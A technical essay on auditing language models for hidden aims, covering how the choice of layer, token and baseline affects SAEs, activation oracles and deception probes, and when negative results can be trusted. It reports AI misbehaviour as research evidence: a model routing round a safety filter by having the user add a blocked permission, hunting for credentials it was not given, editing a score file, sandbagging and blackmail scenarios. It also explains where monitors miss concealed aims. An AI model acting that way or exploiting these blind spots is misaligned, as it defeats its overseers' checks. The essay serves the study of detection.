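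The reason for choosing a layer matters a great deal when an audit finds no hidden aim, because one may still be readable ten layers away. If the audit does find one, the auditors can check the finding by questioning the model, so a weak reason does little harm.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Further training, in a weaker or stronger form, taught them not to admit the behaviour. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model using one tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess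 was right.

Four of the tools read or change activations:

| Tool | Layer | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 50 | Those where the active features share a theme |
| Logit lens | 50 | Those where the readout differs strongly from the final prediction |
| Activation oracle | 40 | Every position, with five questions at each |
| Steering | 40 | Direction computed at the last token, then added at every token |

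Goodfire had released an SAE for layer 50 of this model, so using that SAE determined the layer. The logit lens works at any layer, and layer 50 was presumably chosen to match the SAE. Layer 40 is halfway through the model, the depth at which the developers of activation oracles had tested them. Sheshadri and colleagues swept the steering strength and the thresholds of the two position filters, but kept the layer fixed.

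The SAE filter starts with the 50 most active features at each position. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes those that only concern syntax, then scores how well the rest fit together. The filter discards positions that score below 0.4 out of 1. This removes noise, but it could also discard a position that holds both the ordinary topic and a hidden aim, because the two could look incoherent together.

The logit lens filter keeps positions where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities at layer 50 and the final layer is above 12. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 12 means that words that are likely at one layer are typically about 160,000 times less likely at the other. Such a gap could reveal something the model won't output, but it could also arise because the logit lens translates the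 activation badly, and the filter doesn't distinguish between the two.

Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the models to set both thresholds. A classifier that knew each model's true behaviour judged whether the tool's output pointed to it, and they chose the threshold that gave the most useful output. An auditor of a new model doesn't have such labels and has to hope that the same thresholds work. The 12 models had all received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools (those that use activations) did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than having no extra tool. The thresholds may not have worked well on those models, or the models may be harder to read.

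The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts, without using activations, and reached 52 to 58 per cent. Among the white-box tools, activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 per cent.

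The comparison can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the tool, because no tool ran at both layer 40 and layer 50. The two most useful white-box tools used layer 40, but so did the worst tool.

An audit can fail even when the layer contains the relevant information. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. For these models, the SAE produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding.

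SAEs helped most clearly on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 of 16 with the SAE and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The SAE result is inflated because this model was one of the 12 used to set the filter, but probably only slightly, since a single threshold fitted to 12 models leaves little room for overfitting.

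### The sandbagging exercise

A model is sandbagging if it hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbagging models with prompts, transcripts and deception probes, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

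The probes indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers. But they also gave false alarms on harmless models, which the red team had given distracting habits such as double negatives. The blue team had trouble calibrating and validating the probes, so it couldn't tell which results to trust.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the auditing game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Both sandbagging models were built from Llama 3.3 70B, the model for which Goodfire had released its layer-50 SAE. An auditor who relies on that SAE can study only layer 50 of models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Studying another model or layer requires training a new SAE.

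Taylor and colleagues warn that success after the game is weak evidence that the blue team could have won, because a team with limited time can try only so many methods and settings. The choice of layer is one of those settings. A meaningless score that ranks the five models at random will put the two sandbaggers on top one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two models out of five. Someone who knows the answer and tries such a score on all 80 layers should expect it to seem to work on about eight. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so those eight would tend to be next to each other, which would make the result look more convincing than it is.

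### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each activation oracle by training a copy of the model it would read to answer questions about activations. To find out whether a model is hiding a word, for example, an auditor runs it on a prompt and saves its activations at one layer. The oracle's own prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each saved vector $v_i$ to the oracle's vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

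$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction rescales the saved vector to length 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ makes it as long as the oracle's own vector. After this rescaling, a massive activation at the first token is no larger than any other token's activation, so it can't dominate the others as it would in an average.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. The oracles answered questions about system prompts, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the saved tokens. The activations came in equal parts from 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the model's depth. None came from models with secrets, so reading secrets from such models tests whether the training generalizes. One weakness is that the oracles usually give an answer even when they have little information.

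### One token or the whole prompt

Karvonen and colleagues compared two inputs: the activations of every token in the prompt, and the activation of one token likely to hold the information. The full prompt worked better in every test except a game in which 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. In that game, the template token that opens the assistant's turn worked better.

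An oracle trained only on the questions about system prompts named the word 4.4 per cent of the time when given the full prompt and 21.6 per cent when given only the token at the start of the model's turn. The fully trained oracle, with about 15 times as many examples, scored 21 per cent from the full prompt. Choosing a better token therefore helped about as much as adding more than 900,000 training examples. This is likely because the prompt never mentions the word, so most of its tokens carry no information about it, while the model has to prepare its reply at the start of its turn.

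In another test, the models had learned to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. Reading only the last ten tokens raised accuracy from 97 to 99.5 per cent.

Karvonen and colleagues found these improvements because they knew the secrets. They point out that tuning the choice of tokens may be difficult in a real audit, where there are no labels, and they recommend the full prompt as a default. The advice is reasonable, but the full prompt was the worse choice in the secret-word game, which is the closest of these tests to an audit for concealed knowledge.

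Another drawback of using the full prompt is that the more activations an oracle receives, the more easily it can reconstruct the text and answer from that, without using any information the model added. Karvonen and colleagues used more single-token examples in the classification training for this reason. The problem doesn't arise when a secret word is absent from the prompt, but it may arise in their test of hidden instructions, where the prompt contains the instruction in an encoded form that a capable oracle might decode.

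Some questions need many tokens. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given activations from only the last token, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. It needed about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B, which answered the same question from the text. False details also became rarer as the number of tokens rose. The best number of tokens depends on the question, because a secret word may be readable at a single position, while the reasons for dropping an approach build up over a passage.

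### Layer sweeps with oracles

Karvonen and colleagues used the halfway layer for their main tests because an earlier paper had found it best. The layer at 75 per cent of the model's depth did worse at revealing secrets. On ordinary classification, the oracles worked about equally well from 25 to 75 per cent of the depth and much worse in the first tenth. Testing only on these easy tasks would therefore have suggested that the choice between the two layers hardly matters.

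Bauer and colleagues ran a fuller sweep on Qwen3-8B, where performance peaked at layer 22 of 36, about 62 per cent of the depth. On a set of tests scored so that 0 means chance, layer 22 beat the halfway layer by 0.025, and using layers 21 to 25 together gave a larger gain of 0.05. The choice of layer was a modest improvement for this model, since better training conversations alone raised the original oracle's score of 0.244 by 0.066. Bauer and colleagues suggest about 65 per cent of the depth as a simple choice but add that the best depth may differ between models and uses.

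It does differ, sometimes enormously. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, played the secret-word game with four models and tested every layer:

| Model | Layers | Where the word is readable | Trained depths in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layers 9 to 32 | 50% and 75% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | Layers 37 to 58 | 75% |
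| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | About 24 to 50% of the depth | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | Layers 31 to 59 | 50% and 75% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy at the halfway layer was 6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent expected from guessing among 20 possible words. At 75 per cent of the depth it was 41 per cent, though other measurements in the paper put this figure at 23 and 35 per cent. An auditor who used the customary halfway layer could easily have reported that the model held no hidden information.

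The table also helps explain the earlier comparison, in which Karvonen and colleagues tested three secrets at depths of 50 and 75 per cent. Two of the three were in Gemma-2-9B, where the word is hardest to read in the second half of the layers, so the halfway layer was bound to look better than a later one. The useful range in that model begins about a quarter of the way up. A depth of 62 per cent would be within the useful range for the other three models but outside it for Gemma-2-9B.

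For three of the four models, Torrielli and colleagues picked the trained depth with the highest accuracy, which again requires knowing the secret. They also asked the oracle the same question 20 times and found that answers it repeated often were more likely to be right. An auditor without labels could look for layers where the answers agree, although Torrielli and colleagues tested agreement as a measure of confidence, not as a way to choose a layer.

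An oracle can also fail even when the layer is well chosen. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) followed Karvonen and colleagues in using the halfway layer of Qwen3-8B, layer 18, and read the tokens of the model's reply. Layer 18 was a safe choice because it lies well inside the range in the table.

For models that hid a word but gave helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35 per cent for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Training on word-hiding models had been expected to make oracles specialists in finding the word. When an oracle failed to name the word, linear probes could still find it inside the oracle. A sweep with such an oracle could reject every layer of a model even though the word is readable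 in many of them.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

For the system card (the safety report published with a model) on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic searched transcripts from the model's training for SAE features related to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts. For each transcript, it took a feature's highest activation across all tokens and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set.

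A feature's maximum activation tends to rise with transcript length, so the threshold is fair only if the comparison transcripts are about as long as the ones being searched. The threshold is set so that each feature flags about 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts. With 50 independent features, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one.

There were far too many flags to treat each one as a verdict, so Anthropic used them to decide which transcripts to read. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. Staff then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for the files that would be used to grade its work.

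*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, says the SAE is at a middle layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. This is close to the best depth in the sweep by Bauer and colleagues, and it would suit three of the four models in the table above. However, those models are much smaller than Mythos Preview, and the tests concerned secret words and questions about reasoning, so the results only weakly support using the same depth to find deception in Mythos Preview.

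Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, which is similar to the activation oracle but was trained without labelled answers. The verbalizer describes one token's activation at a time and can invent details, so Anthropic looks for concepts that appear consistently and treats them as solid evidence, especially when they recur at several positions. This is a sensible guard against random errors but is less effective against systematic ones, because attention copies information between tokens and the same verbalizer produces every description.

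One episode shows why token position can matter. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add the setting instead. As it wrote out this plan, SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, but these came from an earlier point, when the filter first blocked the model. Anthropic concludes that the model represented getting around a check without regarding it as wrong. That may be correct, but the model's assessment could have changed between the two points. Running the verbalizer on the tokens of the plan would allow a more direct comparison.

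The card also reports causal tests, which provide the strongest of the four reasons. In another episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic changed the strength of an "unsafe and risky code" feature at what the card calls an intermediate layer. Weakening the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also made the model search less, because it more often stopped and refused.

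This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour at that layer, though it doesn't show that another layer would be worse. It also complicates monitoring, because if a strong activation can lead to a refusal, the highest value in a transcript may mark the moment when the model decided to behave well. Anthropic found this double role for several features. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. An active feature of this kind is consistent with such awareness, but doesn't show whether the feature is pushing the model towards the action or away from it.

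Researchers using the Jacobian lens depend less on a single layer because they can read the lens's words at many layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) supports these readings with interventions. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" before the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changes the answer to 6.

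In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these patterns and related ones, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognizing that the scenario was staged.

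The evidence is weaker for an example from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Both words fit, but reading the top ten words at 30 layers over a 5,000-token transcript gives 1.5 million words, and some will seem incriminating by chance.

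Comparison with a model that isn't misbehaving helps rule this out. Anthropic compared a model trained to sabotage code with an unmodified model. At the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" in the sabotage-trained model, but no such words in the unmodified one.

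## Whether findings survive other reasonable choices

Two careful researchers can study the same model at different layers and tokens and report different findings. Testing many sites, each a layer at one token position, makes a researcher less likely to miss a concept but more likely to get a false positive.

### The best of 400 guesses

Suppose a researcher trains probes at 20 layers and 20 token positions, and tests all 400 on 100 items, half of them in each class. Suppose too that none of the sites carries any information. Each probe is then guessing, so its accuracy averages 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single probe has a 0.176 per cent chance of getting 65 or more items right. If the 400 tests are independent, the chance that at least one probe does so is

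$$1-(1-0.00176)^{400} \approx 0.51$$

and the best probe scores about 65 per cent on average. Anyone who saw only that score would find it hard to put down to luck.

As with any sweep, the remedy is a separate test set. The winning probe did best on the first 100 items by chance, so its expected accuracy on 100 new ones is 50 per cent. The researcher can use the new set for this only once. If they see 52 per cent and then try the runner-up on the same items, the second set becomes part of the sweep.

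With little data, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data, chooses a layer on one part and scores it on the rest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this with 444 programming tasks and counted how often each layer was chosen.

Results at real sites are correlated. For example, probes at layers 20 and 21 tend to get the same items wrong. The best score averages about 59 per cent if the 400 sites behave like 20 independent ones, and 50 per cent if every probe gives the same answers. Correlation therefore shrinks the bias, but it is hard to guess by how much.

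Shuffling the labels measures it directly. The researcher assigns the labels at random, repeats the whole sweep, records the best score, and does this $B$ times. A formula that Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend for such comparisons then gives the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled sweeps whose best score is at least the real one}\}}{B+1}$$

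With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The shuffled sweeps use the same correlated sites as the real sweep, so no separate correction for correlation is needed.

### How large the bias has been

In language models, the measured bias is often small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and compared the highest layer accuracy with the accuracy of a layer chosen on separate data. The difference averaged between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, but its nested procedure searched over a classifier setting, not layers.

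Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger effect in models of electrical brain activity. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer beat the output layer when chosen on test data but did worse than it when chosen on validation data. One test set contained only 159 recordings from four people, so a layer could easily suit those four by chance.

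Only part of the 0.034 is luck, because choosing a layer on validation data can also select one that really is worse. On average, the best layer's true score is between the two figures.

When several layers perform almost equally well, this affects claims about location more than claims about accuracy. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), using any of a model's top three layers instead of the best one changed the main correlation by at most 0.015. In the study of programming tasks, accuracy peaked at layer 30, but accuracy at the neighbouring layers was statistically indistinguishable from that peak.

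### What an untrained network scores

A separate test set can't remove every misleading result. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

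Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT. They gave it random weights, ran 300 film-review sentences through it and tested every layer for directions that correlate with sentiment. Many correlations were nominally significant, though correcting for the number of tests should remove those. A larger test showed a problem that is harder to fix. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies.

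Random weights scramble the words' vectors without making them identical, so a probe can still learn which words go with praise. The random copy resembles the layer-0 baseline, except that it also includes whatever the architecture does without training. The choice of baseline can also change which layers a finding appears to hold for. Probes for parts of speech beat a simple baseline at every layer, but they beat the random copies only at the middle layers.

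### Running every defensible analysis

Even with a fair test, a finding may depend on a choice that another researcher would have made differently. A multiverse analysis repeats a study with every defensible combination of choices and reports how the conclusions vary. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to psychology, where Steegen and colleagues re-ran a study of how the menstrual cycle and relationship status affect women's political preferences. They found that the result depended heavily on who counted as "single".

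The number of combinations grows quickly, since ten choices with five options each give almost ten million. Bell and colleagues therefore run a sample of combinations, fit a statistical model to predict the remaining results, and then run the combinations that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. They applied this method to a dispute about which of two training methods produces better image classifiers, and found that the answer depended almost entirely on the learning rate.

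Adding combinations of choices doesn't always help. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recounts criticism that an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations exaggerated the uncertainty because most of them were inferior. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only assumptions that someone is prepared to defend. For example, a probe on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token would add failures without testing the finding, because that token's vector is the same in every prompt.

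### Early layers or late layers?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery, which searches for the connections in a model that together carry out a task. The model was GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 32,491 connections between its components, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

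The analysis varied seven settings, including how to disable a connection, how to measure the damage and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. One search method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a claim that it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and is sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses produce claim $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

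$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This came to 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, found in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, found in 28.5 per cent, was a sparse circuit in late layers.

Mahale varied the settings of the circuit search, and its conclusions included which layers were involved. Because the study did not vary which layer a researcher probes, it is only indirect evidence about probing. It does show that a claim about where a model does something can depend on settings unrelated to location.

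Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and slightly more had 5,000 or 10,000. The large circuits all led to one claim, presumably the early-layer one. It is not very surprising that a circuit with nearly a third of the model's connections has a different centre from one with ten. Disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent when only circuits of equal size were compared and size was left out of the claim. Random circuits disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time. The 27.1 per cent figure is the fairer measure of disagreement about location, and it is still high for a choice between three parts of a model.

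Fixing the measure of damage, the most influential setting, still left disagreement at 59.4 per cent, so standardising one setting would not have solved the problem. The evidence comes from one small model, one task and one software library. The rule for choosing circuit size also discarded results unevenly, and just over half of the remaining circuits used the same one of four measures. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second small model but had not done so when the paper appeared.

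### A threshold for filing evidence

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that includes, in a passage Mahale quotes, "the general logic of the AI system". The paper proposes accepting a circuit-based claim only if enough defensible analyses agree on it:

$$\max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of dissent. The loosest tolerance in the study, 20 per cent, requires 80 per cent agreement. The most common claim reached about half that level. This criterion is a proposal and not part of the Act.

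The criterion is easy to compute and doesn't require a regulator to decide which settings are correct. But it favours vague claims, since a claim that fits every circuit always passes. The result also depends on which analyses the company declares. Requiring a citation for each option helps, but a company that probes three neighbouring layers could still count nearly the same result three times. Every analysis may also support the same false claim, such as that the model represents deception, when the analyses have only detected a giveaway word in the dataset.

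### What mattered most in 2,000 deception probes

Evidence from probes is more reassuring about the choice of layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe's training data placed the same factual statements after system prompts asking for honesty and for deception. The researchers varied the prompt wording, the kind of facts, the layer and the tokens, then calculated how much of the variance in performance each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

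| Choice | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Training facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Tokens | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These shares depend on the options tested. The Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all between about half and three-quarters of the depth. Including layer 2 would probably have raised the share for layer choice. The prompts varied far more widely, with dozens of pairs that included controls for things like jokes and role-play. If the 2,000 probes included those controls, they would have raised the share for prompts, because a probe trained to detect jokes would not be expected to detect lies.

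The token options were different parts of the reply, such as its first five tokens, and the probes apparently averaged over whichever part they used. The 0.6 per cent therefore doesn't conflict with the Gemini tests, where averaging missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long text. An average can also mask opposite effects. If layer 20 works best for detecting concealment and layer 31 for detecting outright lies, the differences partly cancel.

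Within those limits, a researcher with little time would gain more by varying the training prompts than by trying another middle layer. On one set of lies told under pressure, probes trained on the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while probes trained on prompts about dishonesty under pressure had 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the better prompts after seeing the test results, so selection bias inflates the gain. Some of the gain is still real, because when they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent by chance.

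The measure of success can change the conclusion even when the probe stays the same. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe caught only 18.9 per cent of the false statements when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of neutral turns, and 56.8 per cent when it was set to flag 2 per cent.

### Right layer, wrong direction

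A probe can also fail on new data even when the information is present at the site it reads. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, using activations averaged over each reply at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC on a sandbagging test was 0.606. A probe trained on examples from that test, with the same layer and pooling, reached 0.869.

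The first probe had learned a direction that suited the role-playing texts. To find a better one, Yoo and Skapars split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation. They used labelled examples from the new test to choose about 14 of these, but still trained the probe only on the role-playing texts. The score rose to 0.832. When a language model chose the directions from written descriptions, without seeing the new test, the score rose only to 0.662.

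The experiments cover one model, one layer and one training set, and the researchers did not check whether removing these directions changes the model's behaviour. Still, the gap between 0.606 and 0.869 is large enough that someone who had seen only the lower score might have moved to another layer, or concluded that the model doesn't represent this kind of deception.

### Proposals for reporting

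*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their different methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to report their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a fixed format, so that an auditor can recompute the results. They also propose a public platform for failed replications and partial results, where researchers would develop and keep revising guidelines.

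Their worked example is an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors approve the prompts, baselines and choice of components, but object to measuring success by the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose patching an activation raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "not urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the two labels are still equally likely. Comparing their scores directly would show no effect.

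Lan and colleagues offer their lists as examples, not as a finished standard, and they haven't tested the platform. Their brief advice on location is that auditors should check that the patched components match the claim. The lists don't include a check of why the researchers chose a particular layer or token.

Other proposals cover part of this. Jeon and colleagues recommend using validation data to choose the layer and publishing the results for every layer. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state what a claim covers, how uncertain it is and which alternatives remain open, though they exempt exploratory work.

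### An audit record with 60 results

The following record is invented, but it shows how these proposals could fit together. The auditors want to know whether the activations of a 40-layer chat model distinguish lies from honest answers. A reply counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly when it has no incentive to lie. They have 600 replies for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing, half of them lies, with different topics in each set. Before seeing any scores, they write down their choices:

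| Choice | Options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 25, 40, 50, 60 and 75% | The best layers in earlier studies mostly fall in this range |
| Tokens | User's message, template tokens after it, first 20 reply tokens, whole reply | The model may prepare a lie before it answers or while it answers |
| Pooling | Mean, maximum, last token | The evidence may be spread out, brief or gathered at the end |
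| Final site | Highest validation accuracy, with ties going to the earliest layer | The test set stays unused until the end |
| Main baseline | A classifier that counts words in the prompt and reply | Lies may use different words |

Each token set contains several tokens, because with a single token all three pooling rules would give the same result and there would be fewer than 60 distinct analyses. The tie-break follows Bajwa and Poesio, who used training data to pick the earliest of the best layers so that the choice couldn't bias their tests.

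The auditors then publish all 60 validation accuracies, in per cent:

| Tokens and pooling | 25% depth | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, mean | 58 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 57 |
| Message, maximum | 54 | 56 | 58 | 57 | 55 |
| Message, last | 57 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 59 |
| Template, mean | 60 | 66 | 69 | 68 | 63 |
| Template, maximum | 59 | 64 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| Template, last | 61 | 68 | 72 | 71 | 65 |
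| First 20, mean | 63 | 72 | 77 | 78 | 70 |
| First 20, maximum | 58 | 65 | 69 | 70 | 64 |
| First 20, last | 60 | 67 | 71 | 73 | 66 |
| Whole reply, mean | 66 | 76 | 81 | 82 | 74 |
| Whole reply, maximum | 57 | 63 | 66 | 68 | 62 |
| Whole reply, last | 61 | 69 | 74 | 75 | 68 |

The highest validation score is 82 per cent, from the probe on the average over the whole reply at 60 per cent of the model's depth. That probe scores 79 per cent on the test set, with a standard error of 2 points. The word-counting classifier scores 68 per cent on both sets, and a probe on a randomly initialized copy of the model scores 66. In 99 sweeps with shuffled labels, the best validation score never exceeds 61 per cent, so the p-value is 0.01. The auditors report a gain of 11 points over counting words, which is more relevant than the gain of 29 points over guessing.

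Only 18 of the 60 analyses beat the word counts. With 30 per cent agreement, the claim that activations reveal lies better than words do would fail badly by Mahale's criterion. But because of causal masking, the 15 analyses of the user's message can't reflect what the model went on to write, so they test a different question, whether the model is likely to lie. Of the ten analyses that average over reply tokens, eight beat the word counts, and both failures are at 25 per cent depth. These results support a narrower claim, that between about 40 and 75 per cent depth, the average activation over the reply distinguishes lies better than the word counts do.

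For the causal check, the auditors remove the probe's direction at the chosen layer while the model, given an incentive to lie, answers 400 new questions. This lowers the share of lies from 60 to 45 per cent, whereas removing a random direction lowers it only to 59. Accuracy on ordinary questions falls from 91 to 90 per cent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in lies.

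The last entry lists what the auditors did not examine: the other 35 layers, the system prompt, replies longer than 500 tokens, languages other than English, probes that combine layers, and lies the model tells without an incentive. Readers can then see that the record contains no evidence about these.

### What a negative result is worth

If the auditors had tested only the maximum over the user's message at 25 per cent depth, they would have measured 54 per cent and might have reported that the model doesn't represent lying. The other 59 results show that this conclusion could be very wrong. A concept may be readable at another layer or token, or along a direction that the training examples didn't reveal.

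A small test can also miss a weak signal at the right site. If a probe's true accuracy is 60 per cent and the researcher requires at least 59 correct answers out of 100, which keeps false positives below 5 per cent, the probe falls short nearly four times in ten.

How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on how often the method would have found the concept. Suppose auditors think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and their method never gives a false alarm. If it detects such aims 30 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers the probability to

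$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%$$

If it detects them 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 9 per cent. Auditors can estimate the detection rate by trying the same sites and settings on models with known hidden aims, such as those in AuditBench. Lan and colleagues recommend that a method recover known mechanisms before anyone applies it to an opaque model. The estimate may be too high if the planted aims are easier to find than real ones.

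### Cost and coverage

Probing many sites takes little extra computation, because a model computes all its layers each time it processes a text. Storage is the bigger constraint. For 1,200 texts of 500 tokens, with 5,120 two-byte numbers per vector, five layers take about 31 gigabytes and all 40 take about 246. Five spread-out layers are a reasonable compromise, since neighbouring layers usually give similar results. Méloux and colleagues point out that many controls also take little computation for large models, because shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the model and researchers can reuse saved activations.

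Causal checks take far more compute, because the model has to write new replies for each one. Testing 400 questions with the probe's direction removed, and again with a random direction removed, takes 800 replies per site. Doing this for all 60 analyses would take 48,000 replies.

Auditors can therefore probe widely and intervene at only a few sites. They shouldn't choose those sites by probe accuracy alone, because the best layer for reading a concept is often not the best for changing behaviour. In the invented audit, auditors would learn more from a second intervention at the template tokens than from one at the layer next to the best-performing layer, because it would test whether the model prepares the lie before it writes the first word.
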